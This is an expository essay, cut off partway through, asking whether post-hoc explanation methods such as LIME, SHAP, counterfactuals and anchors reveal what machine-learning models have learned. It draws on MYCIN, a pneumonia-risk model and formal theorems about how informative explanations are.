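# Do post-hoc explanations reveal what a model has learned?

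## What a post-hoc explanation is, and what a model can be said to have learned

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that someone produces after the output exists, without simplifying the model. It can be a list of the factors that counted for and against a loan application, a heat map laid over a photograph, a sentence about what would have changed the result, or a paragraph of prose. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models whose workings their staff cannot follow, and the people affected often want to know why a decision was made. The research field that tries to answer them is called explainable AI. Whether its methods show what a model has learned depends partly on the method and partly on which of at least three meanings of "learned" is intended.

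### A model as a fitted function

Most models that make decisions about people come from supervised learning. Developers collect a large set of examples, each pairing an input with the correct output, such as an old loan application and a record of whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs on these examples come close to the recorded ones. The result is a decision function, a fixed rule that gives an output for any input, including new ones. A bank can then set a cut-off and refuse every applicant whose predicted chance of repaying falls below it.

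This procedure does not test why an output goes with an input. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that training usually aims only to minimise error, and that a model can do this through correlation alone. The revised magazine version adds the example of a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on new images from the same collection.

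If a bank scores applicants by adding up five weighted numbers, anyone can see how the model works by looking at the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, accordingly call a simple model its own best explanation. The owner of a large neural network can also look up every parameter, but there are millions of them, or up to trillions in the largest language models, and none has a label such as "income". The effect of one input also depends on the values of the others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain that the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance in a linear image model, but a deep network's score is too nonlinear to interpret this way.

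Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides attempts to make models understandable into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?").

A model can be transparent as a whole, if a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. It can be transparent in its parts, if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Or its training algorithm can be transparent, as when someone can prove that training a linear model will converge to a single solution. Post-hoc methods try to extract useful information from an opaque model without making it transparent in any of these ways. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) make a similar distinction in *Explaining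 Explanations in AI*, between how a model works internally and how and why it behaved as it did in a given case.

The case for taking post-hoc explanation seriously rests partly on a comparison with people. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, yet loan officers explain their decisions, and customers find the explanations useful. Lipton remarks that the process by which humans make decisions may be distinct from the process by which they explain them. Post-hoc explanation is also practical, because a bank can explain the model it already has instead of replacing it with a simpler, perhaps less accurate one. Lipton admits that the line between post-hoc explanation and transparency is not entirely sharp, because some after-the-fact analysis tries to find out what particular parameters do, and he counts that as transparency.

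### One refusal, explained seven ways

A hypothetical applicant earns £30,000, has a middling credit score and two late payments on record, and has held the same job for nine years. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 35 per cent. The bank's cut-off is 50 per cent, so it turns her down.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a model's output without looking inside the model. The program makes thousands of altered copies of her application, runs each through the model, gives the most weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results. She receives the weights, which show low income and late payments counting against her and long employment counting in her favour. Altering an application is harder than altering a text, where the program can simply delete a word. Every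 application includes an income, so the method has to compare hers with some other income, and Mittelstadt and colleagues note that it is unclear which one to choose.

SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee, also divides the result among the features. The shares must add up to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction, which is what the model would give without any information about her. If the average is 60 per cent and her prediction is 35 per cent, SHAP might subtract 15 points for income, 14 for late payments and 5 for credit score, and add 9 for the steady job. It calculates the shares with a formula from cooperative game theory that averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added.

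A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients on photographs to produce saliency maps, which highlight the most influential pixels. For the loan applicant, the gradient would list how much the output changes per extra pound of income and per point of credit score. The rate at an income of £30,000 may be quite wrong at £40,000. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network and, unlike LIME, requires access to the inside of the model. Researchers group LIME weights, SHAP scores and gradients together as feature attributions because each method gives every input feature a score for its share in the output.

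The applicant herself may care more about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example almost identical to her case, in which the applicant was refused because her income was £30,000 and would have been offered the loan at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, that would have received a different decision. There are normally several. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) gives one that combines a new income with a new account balance. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes what the output depends on, and that this dependence need not match anything in the world. They compare it to the reasoning of a person who finds someone trustworthy for being a Capricorn: "if he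 were not a Capricorn, I would not trust him" can be an accurate report of that person's belief even though it is worthless as a guide to character.

An anchor, by contrast, gives conditions under which the decision would stay the same. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines it as an if-then rule that keeps the output fixed in nearly all similar cases, whatever the other features are, and sets the threshold at 95 per cent. The applicant's anchor might be that if income is under £32,000 and there are two or more late payments, the model refuses the application. The paper also gives a real example, a model that predicted bad loans on the website Lending Club. A score of 649 or less on the American FICO credit scale was enough by itself for that model to predict "bad loan".

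A loan officer might prefer an explanation based on past cases. Lipton describes one way to find them, which is to look up the past applications whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of the current application. Another way is to find the training examples that most influenced the output, as Koh and Liang (2017) do in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines an example's influence as positive if removing it from the training set should lower the model's confidence in the prediction. The two methods can select different past applications.

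Finally, she might get a written explanation, such as "Your income is modest for a loan of this size, and your record shows recent missed payments." A second model can write this. If a language model made the decision, it can also write the explanation itself, which is then called a self-explanation. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another, trained to reproduce explanations that human players had given, put the strategy into words. These explanations could be plausible, meaning that they sounded right to people, but still lack faithfulness, meaning a match with what actually produced the moves, because the second model's training did not reward such a match.

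### Local and global

All seven accounts are local explanations, meaning that each concerns one output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs. An example would be a small decision tree built to imitate the bank's model on every applicant.

LIME approximates a short stretch of the boundary between approval and refusal with a straight line. The line may fit well there and give no idea of the boundary's shape further away. Ribeiro and colleagues note in the LIME paper that a feature that matters across the whole population may hardly matter for one applicant, and vice versa. For example, credit score could decide most of the bank's cases and play almost no part in this one.

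People do apply local explanations to cases they don't cover, and often nothing in the explanation shows where it stops applying. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain how a sentiment model rates a sentence containing "not bad", and the word "not" gets a positive weight. A reader could reasonably conclude that "not" raises this model's rating, and would then be wrong about "not good". An anchor works better here because it includes the conditions under which it holds, though it explains nothing when those conditions aren't met. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local approximations with Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where it fails, whereas a refused applicant who is given a list of weights doesn't know where her list stops applying.

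There are ways to move from explaining single predictions to explaining the whole model, all with drawbacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest picking a set of representative cases and showing the explanation of each. Alongside their saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues presented a global technique in which they started from a blank image and adjusted the pixels to make the network's score for a chosen class as high as they could. The resulting image showed what the network associated with the class as a whole, independent of any photograph. One can also imitate the entire model with a simple one, but a simple imitation of a complicated function has to get some of it wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how simple the imitation is, the range of inputs it covers and how accurate it is over that range.

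### Three things a model can have learned

Suppose the bank says that its model "has learned to spot risky borrowers". This could be a claim about behaviour, meaning that the model refuses certain kinds of application. In that sense, what the model has learned is its decision function, and one can check a statement about it by trying cases. Counterfactuals do very well by this standard, because anybody with access to the model can enter £45,000 and see whether the answer changes.

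The claim could also be about the internal representations and steps that produce the behaviour. Two networks might give the same output for every possible applicant but compute it differently, with only one using an intermediate quantity that resembles financial stability. Methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as LIME and anchors, could not tell them apart.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what happens inside networks by reverse-engineering them. In late 2025, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic wrote of large language models, on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Since then, at least the parts of these networks have begun to look easier to understand. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons,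 the basic units of a network, even in very large models. His colleagues make the technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A decision can still be unreadable if it depends on too many readable parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions nearly intact. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Two leading teams have moved away from full reverse-engineering towards more practical goals: Google DeepMind's,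 as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains, and Anthropic's, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

Most people who hear the bank's sentence probably take it in yet another way, as a claim that there are real regularities in who repays and that the model has picked them up. This sense matters to a scientist or doctor who hopes to learn from a model, but an explanation read this way can do harm even when it is accurate. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. An explanation that listed asthma as lowering the risk would have correctly described both the model's behaviour and the records, but a doctor who took it as a fact about the disease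 might have held back the treatment that kept those patients alive.

A post-hoc explanation can help people find a flaw in a model if they know enough about the subject to recognise it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing, which looks like a reason to trust it. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Readers could recognise this as a flaw because they already knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. If a medical model relied on a blood marker that no doctor had heard of, the same kind of explanation would leave open whether the model had found something new about a disease or a quirk of one hospital's paperwork.

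So anyone who claims that an explanation reveals what a model has learned needs to say which sense of "learned" they mean. The refused applicant's case raises three further questions. How much can she learn from her weights or her counterfactual about the model, beyond her own application? Do they give the causes of the refusal, or reasons that make it look acceptable, which a bank could supply even if the causes were different? How does reading them affect her judgement, especially if the model was wrong about her?

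## Explaining a decision and conveying knowledge

A bank could explain a decision without conveying much knowledge of its model. For example, it could give the refused applicant an accurate account of her refusal that still leaves her unable to predict what the model would do with her brother's application.

Explaining a decision means saying why the model produced a particular output for a particular input. The explanation succeeds if it is faithful, even if the reader learns nothing she can use again. Conveying knowledge means teaching a person something the model has learned that she can use on new cases. Success here depends on her as well as on the explanation, so evaluating it requires checking what she can do afterwards.

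Three tests can show whether an explanation has taught a person what a model has learned: whether she can predict what the model will do with cases she hasn't seen, whether she can do the model's task better than before without using the model, and whether she can tell when she should not apply the model's rule. A person can pass one test and fail another. For example, someone who knows that a classifier labels everything orange a basketball can predict the classifier's labels very well but is no better at recognising basketballs. Researchers can run these tests as ordinary before-and-after experiments, as some have done by teaching chess grandmasters concepts from a chess program.

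In an example from Lipton, a PhD student asks her adviser where to send a paper, and the adviser names one conference. The advice may be good, but it conveys too little for the student to combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Adding a reason would not necessarily help. Suppose the adviser picked the conference because no other deadline fell that month. That reason would be true and complete, but it wouldn't help her decide where to send her next paper. A remark about the kind of work the conference's reviewers like would help, even if it had played little part in the adviser's choice.

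### MYCIN and its explanations

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It is a good test case because its explanations were about as faithful as explanations can be, and one of its developers later tried to teach with them.

Unlike the bank's model, MYCIN did not learn from data. Its developers worked with doctors to write several hundred if-then rules. Most conclusions had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions supported them. The program worked backwards from its goals. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it looked up the rules that could identify the organism, then looked for the facts those rules needed, and asked the doctor using it for any that only the doctor could supply.

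As it ran, MYCIN recorded each goal, the rules it had tried and why any rule had failed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the explanation facility used this record. When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted it. Typing WHY again showed the goal and the rule behind that one. HOW showed the rules that had established a fact. After the consultation, the doctor could ask why the program had ruled out streptococcus and see which clause of which rule had failed. The facility was meant to give users access to as much of the system's knowledge as possible. Scott and colleagues thought printing the rules could be enough, as long as the rules adequately showed why the program had acted.

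Unlike LIME's weights, these printouts showed the rules that had actually run, so there was no approximation to go wrong.

MYCIN had also done well in several formal evaluations, and its rules seemed to be suitable material for teaching infectious disease. William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used them to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) writes that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student. He reports no controlled trial, so his paper can't establish how much students learned. His evidence is a close study of the rules, which shows what a student could not have learned from them, however carefully she read.

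### What rule 543 leaves out

Rule 543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

In a consultation that Clancey prints, the program asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host" (someone with weak defences against infection). The user types WHY three times. The program first replies that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, then that this will help determine whether Smith has received corticosteroids, and finally that rule 543 requires information about corticosteroids. Each step is accurate. A student who followed them would know exactly why the program had asked its question, but would still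 have many questions of her own.

She might wonder what steroids have to do with these bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body. Clancey calls this kind of knowledge the support for a rule, and MYCIN had none of it. The program could work without it because the steps from steroids to *E. coli* are much the same in every patient, so nobody needed to write them down as conditions.

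She might also wonder what the three bacteria have in common. All of them are gram-negative rods, a large class of bacteria. Steroids are only one thing that can make a patient a compromised host. A very low white blood cell count is another sign of one, and a separate MYCIN rule linked a low count to the same three bacteria. Clancey calls groupings like these structure. MYCIN's knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A student who has only the printouts sees two unrelated rules, while a student who knows the structure can learn one pattern, that compromised hosts get infections from unusual organisms, and use it to make a sensible guess about a risk factor she has never met.

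Clancey also discusses the order of the questions, under the name of strategy. Part of the order made medical sense. About 40 rules open with the same three clauses as rule 543, and the program took clauses in sequence, so it settled whether the patient had meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to suspect. The people who wrote the rules had in effect written a plan for narrowing down the diagnosis, but they wrote it as ordinary conditions, and the program could not explain why one came before another.

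Other parts of the order had no medical meaning. When several rules applied to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and rule 543 concerns steroids, so the program could ask about drinking first simply because of the numbering. A faithful answer to "why did you ask about alcohol first?" would cite the rule numbers. A student who assumed the order reflected good medical practice would have drawn a false conclusion from an accurate record.

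The rules were least useful for handling exceptions. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey explains that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but that is a poor reason to withhold it if the infection might kill the child. "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it", he writes. He also recalls an outbreak of a form of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally caught it. Unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A doctor who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases even though they broke all the rules.

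The printouts probably did well on the test of prediction, since a persistent student with the whole rule set could work out what MYCIN would conclude. They helped her much less with diagnosing patients herself, and hardly at all with exceptions.

Part of the gap could be repaired. Clancey wrote a program that restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that drinking gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs, and that an alcoholic patient is a compromised host. He also helped rebuild the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, with the disease categories and the diagnostic plan written out separately. Later designers of expert systems went further and had programs reconstruct an explanation apart from their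 own reasoning. Printing MYCIN's old rules differently could not have produced the knowledge about steroids and immunity, because the program had never contained it. The rebuilding took many hours of talks with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to say what their clauses were for. The owner of a neural network is worse off because it has no rule authors to consult.

An unfaithful explanation can teach well. Medical students used to picture bacteria eating glucose to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biological research had discredited this account, but it remained a useful way to remember a correct rule. Presumably, the picture could mislead a student who used it to reason about a case the rule doesn't cover.

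### Doubts about "What Mycin Knows"

When Clancey was new to the Mycin project, he wrote "What Mycin Knows" on his printed listing of the rules. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls this somewhat fatuous and proposes "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" as a more accurate label. He had come to think that having knowledge does not mean possessing certain things, and that carrying a list of rules in his pocket does not make a person intelligent.

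If Clancey is right, MYCIN had no knowledge of its own to convey, and talk of passing on what a system knows is partly figurative. He also came to reject the idea of knowledge transfer that had guided the whole project, in which experts had knowledge stored in their heads, engineers wrote it down without adding anything, and students received it. He compares the engineers to priests handing down commandments. Students also needed to know how the rules related to medical practice that nobody had formalised, including why doctors classify diseases at all and when the classification misleads them.

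One can accept all this and still keep the three tests, because they concern what a person can do and don't require knowledge to be an object inside the program. The teaching method that Clancey came to prefer is close to these tests. He writes that if he could start again, he would show students some cases that MYCIN handled well and then challenge them to defeat it by finding new cases in the clinic and explaining why the program failed. A student who can do this must be able to predict what the program will do and have some idea of where its rules stop working.

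MYCIN's rules at least represented something that particular doctors knew. A model that learns from hospital records can pick up a pattern that no doctor has thought about.

### The pneumonia model

The model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death came from a mid-1990s research project to predict which patients had a low enough risk to be treated outside hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, in which the most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Researchers found the asthma pattern in a less accurate system that produced readable rules.

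The researchers concluded that the neural network had surely learned the same thing, though the paper describes no test of this. They decided not to use the network on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

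Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, covering 14,199 patients, using a model that people could read. The model has a curve that gives a score for each of 46 features, such as age or heart rate, and it adds these scores to those for ten pairs of features. The graph for asthma shows that having the condition lowers the total. Making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here, as it scored 0.857 while logistic regression scored 0.843. Because the model is transparent and needs no post-hoc explanation, it is a favorable case for explanation. Anything missing from the asthma graph would presumably also be missing from a feature attribution for a neural network with the same 46 inputs.

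The graph does not show the reason for the pattern. None of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received in hospital. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, writes that the team took the asthma rule to the project's doctors, who said that it was probably a true pattern. People with asthma probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and get to care faster, and hospitals probably admit them at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact, but Caruana's more tentative wording seems to fit the evidence better.

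More recent work makes the doctors' explanation more credible. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989. The odds of death were 20 per cent lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18 per cent lower with chronic lung disease and over 30 per cent lower with a history of chest pain, and these results did not depend on the type of model. In separate intensive-care records that do include treatments, patients with severely raised creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, had a lower risk than patients with moderately raised levels and were also more likely to receive continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis. So treatment can produce this kind of reversal, although these records don't show that it did so for asthma.

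Prediction is one of the three tests, and the asthma graph makes it easy. If two patients differ only in that one has asthma, a reader of the graph knows which will get the lower score.

Whether she can now do the task better depends on what the task is. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) argues that the trouble with the 1990s model was that it estimated a patient's chance of surviving with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know the patient's chance of surviving at home without it. Caruana makes the related point that an insurer setting aside money for future care would make better decisions by taking the asthma pattern into account. But learning the pattern perfectly would make a doctor worse at deciding which patients to admit.

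The graph does not show which use is safe, so it fails the test of exceptions. The doctors could tell because they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma.

Caruana and colleagues propose to repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Lasko and colleagues object that the model was built to answer the wrong question, which such a patch doesn't change. They add that the original researchers stated their assumption that the two questions would have similar answers for low-risk patients, but later retellings left this out. The objection looks sound. The records cover only patients in hospital, so the expert would need another source to decide how much asthma should raise the risk. Caruana and colleagues do warn against reading their graphs as causal.

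The researchers still learned things from their readable model. Its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The 1990s team had missed this because the rule-based system had produced no such rules. The researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers checked, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the records gave every normal rate as zero. They therefore learned not to rely on the model in that range.

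Caruana and colleagues were less able to explain the effect of age. The predicted risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance, might explain the first jump. The second could occur because doctors treat the very old differently, or it could be an artefact of the model. Anyone can read these jumps off the graph and use them to predict the model's output, but even the people who built the model were unsure whether the jumps reflect anything about patients.

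### Is it only a difference of degree?

A sceptic could reply that explaining a decision and conveying knowledge differ only in degree. When MYCIN printed rule 543 to explain one question about one patient, the rule covered every patient who met its four conditions. When the refused applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan, she learns how the model treats an application she never made. A reason for one decision nearly always applies to some others. On this view, any explanation that generalises conveys some knowledge, and some explanations just convey more than others.

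Much of this is right. Clancey himself treats explanation as a matter of levels. Any causal account can be broken into finer steps, and the one for tetracycline soon reaches chemical bonding theory. He thinks an explanation satisfies people when it reaches ideas they already accept, so most stop asking once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth. A specialist in infectious disease who read rule 543 would fill in the weakened immune system without noticing. The same printout would convey a good deal to her and very little to a new student, so it makes no sense to sort explanations into those that convey knowledge and those that don't without considering who reads them.

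But how much an explanation helps depends on the task. The asthma graph is very good for predicting the model's output but useless for spotting the patients to whom its pattern shouldn't apply. A student who understands how infections spread might diagnose meningitis well but be very bad at predicting MYCIN, because the program's next question could depend on how someone had numbered the rules. More of the same explanation doesn't always help either. A student could read every rule in MYCIN and still not learn that tetracycline can stain children's developing teeth.

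Developers who show that an explanation is faithful have shown that it explains the decision. To claim that it conveys what the model has learned, they also need to test how well people do on new cases. The applicant's counterfactual holds for her own application with a higher income. It may hold for her brother's too, but she can't tell from the counterfactual alone.

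## What one explanation tells us about the model

If a model is small enough, we can work out exactly what an explanation doesn't tell us about it. Suppose a bank knows only whether each applicant has a steady income and whether she has existing debt, and the four possible combinations are equally common. One applicant has an income and no debt. The bank's model gives her a score of 1, the highest possible, and she receives a SHAP explanation.

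### Two models, one explanation

SHAP works by comparing averages. Let v(J) be the average score when the features in a set J stay at her own values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The SHAP value of feature j is then

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr)$$

where d is the number of features, |J| is the number in J, and the sum runs over every set J that leaves out j. The final bracket is the change in the average when feature j joins the features already fixed. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. Two features have only two orderings, income first or debt first, so each counts for half.

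Suppose the bank uses model A, which gives a score of 0.5 + 0.5·income − 0.5·debt, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The average score is 0.5. Fixing her income first raises the average to 0.75, because among people with an income, those without debt score 1 and those with debt score 0.5. If we fix her lack of debt first, the average rises to 0.75, and fixing her income then raises it to 1. Income adds 0.25 in either order, so its SHAP value is +0.25. The same calculation gives +0.25 for debt, because she has none. The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between her score and the average.

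Model B gives a score of 1 when exactly one of the two features is present, and 0 otherwise. Its average score is also 0.5. Fixing her income first leaves the average at 0.5, because half the people with an income have debt and score 0. Fixing her lack of debt first also leaves it at 0.5, but then fixing her income raises it to 1. Income adds 0 in one ordering and 0.5 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, +0.25. Debt also gets +0.25.

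| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: income, no debt (our applicant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score: income and debt | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Score: neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score: debt, no income | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of income | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| SHAP value of debt | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.125 |

She would naturally take two positive values to mean that having an income and being free of debt both help. This is right for model A, but under model B, someone with no income and no debt could get a loan by going into debt. A person with debt and no income scores 0 under A and 1 under B.

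The explanation does rule out some models. Model C approves anyone who has at least one of the two features. It also gives our applicant a score of 1, but its SHAP values would have been +0.375 and −0.125, so she knows that the bank isn't using Model C.

The applicant learns a fair amount about the people most like her, but the explanation doesn't narrow the range of scores her exact opposite, someone with debt and no income, could have. Before the explanation, the scores of the other three kinds of applicant could have been anything from 0 to 1. From the two SHAP values, she can work out that the two kinds who differ from her in one respect have the same score, s, which is at most 0.5. Her opposite must then score 1 − 2s, which can still be anything from 0 to 1.

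### What an explanation rules out

Real models have many more features, most of them continuous, so nobody can list the possibilities in a table. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for such cases. It starts with a class of functions, F, that contains every decision function the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. When the user sees the model's output for one input, she can discard the functions that would have given a different output, which leaves the set F_predict. When she also sees the explanation, she can discard the functions that would have received a different explanation, which leaves F_explain.

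An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, meaning that it rules out at least one function. This is a very weak requirement. A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Among decision trees, a gradient of zero rules out only those with a step exactly at the input being explained, and nobody would learn anything useful from that.

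An informative explanation restricts what the model might do with other cases. To test for this, we draw some new inputs at random and list every combination of outputs that the functions in F_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if there is any chance that the functions in F_explain cannot produce all of those combinations. A faithful explanation can easily fail this test. For example, "The model gave you 35 per cent because its output was 35 per cent" matches the model perfectly but does not restrict what it might do with other cases.

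For a linear function, a gradient is fully informative, because the gradient and one output together determine the whole function. But if the function may also have wiggles too small to matter to anyone's score, the gradient at one applicant's input might reflect only the wiggle there. The general proof uses the same idea. Take any function that gives the right output for her, and any finite group of other applicants. None of them has exactly her input, so there is a small gap around it, and we can bend the function inside that gap to give it the required gradient without changing anyone else's score. Gradients are therefore uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions and for the class of all polynomials. They are uninformative even for smooth functions with a bounded slope, because the slope can still change abruptly within that bound. They become informative once there is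 also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it draws on much more of the model than a gradient does. Apart from the model's average output, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. When the features are continuous, a randomly chosen applicant almost never does. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of the other applicants in a tiny compartment of their own, with any score, without changing her SHAP values. A tree at most K levels deep has at most 2^K compartments, so it can't do this for arbitrarily many applicants, and SHAP becomes informative.

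The negative result also covers additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, if the curves can be trees of any depth. This is surprising because additive models are SHAP's best case: each SHAP value is exactly the height of that feature's curve at the patient's value, measured from the curve's average. The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues was nearly of this type. One patient's SHAP values would have given one point on each curve, and if a curve can jump anywhere, the rest of it can't be inferred from that point. Doctors who had the whole graph for asthma could see the rest of the curve directly.

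SHAP has another problem when features are correlated. It combines the applicant's income with other people's debts, which can create applicants who could not exist. In an extreme example from Günther and colleagues, two features always have the same value. Someone could change the model's outputs for impossible inputs, where the two features differ, to get the SHAP values they wanted without changing the output for any real case.

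Anchors and counterfactuals each have one version that stays informative even for very complex models. An anchor with 95 per cent precision allows exceptions, and with deep trees these could include any finite group of applicants. An anchor with 100 per cent precision has no exceptions, so it gives the decision for a whole region of inputs. A counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" gives the decision at only one point, and a complicated enough model might refuse the same applicant at £46,000. But if raising her income to £45,000 is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, the model refuses the whole region of inputs closer to her actual application. Günther and colleagues call this a strong counterfactual. They point out that practical programs find counterfactuals by trial-and-error search, which doesn't guarantee that no closer one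 exists. Ordinary counterfactuals become informative if the model is a tree of limited depth, or if there is a limit on how fast the score can change and the explanation includes the score at the counterfactual point.

Where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too (for anchors, Günther and colleagues prove this when the anchors don't overlap), so averaging the SHAP values of many cases, as people sometimes do to get a picture of the whole model, doesn't solve the problem. The proof modifies the function near each explained case in turn.

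The two-feature bank illustrates ambiguity, since even an informative explanation may not settle the one score that somebody wants to know. It is not an example of these theorems, because its SHAP values ruled out model C and so were informative. The bank has only four kinds of applicant, so a random sample soon includes all of them and leaves no unseen inputs on which a model could behave oddly. Günther and colleagues prove something similar for functions on a fixed grid.

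The theorems set a severe standard, because an explanation gets credit only for ruling out a function, not for making it unlikely. A list of the model's actual outputs would also fail it, because a deep enough tree can match every output on the list and do anything elsewhere. Yet few people would call it worthless to test a model on 10,000 past applications. The definition also ignores the counterfactual point itself, although a woman who can raise her income to exactly £45,000 may not need to know anything else. Günther and colleagues would like to extend the framework to arguments that hold with high probability, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data.

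The results are hard to dismiss as a quirk of the definition, though, because they show what a single explanation leaves out. To draw a safe conclusion about other cases, a person also needs to know something about the whole model, such as the depth of its trees or how fast its score can change. Banks do not normally send this information with a list of SHAP values. The theorems assume an honest provider and an exactly computed explanation, so better software or a clearer display would not supply the missing information.

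### Which way does a feature push?

A refused applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would raise her score. For this question, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can be no better than guessing. The result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and an average or baseline output. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual one.

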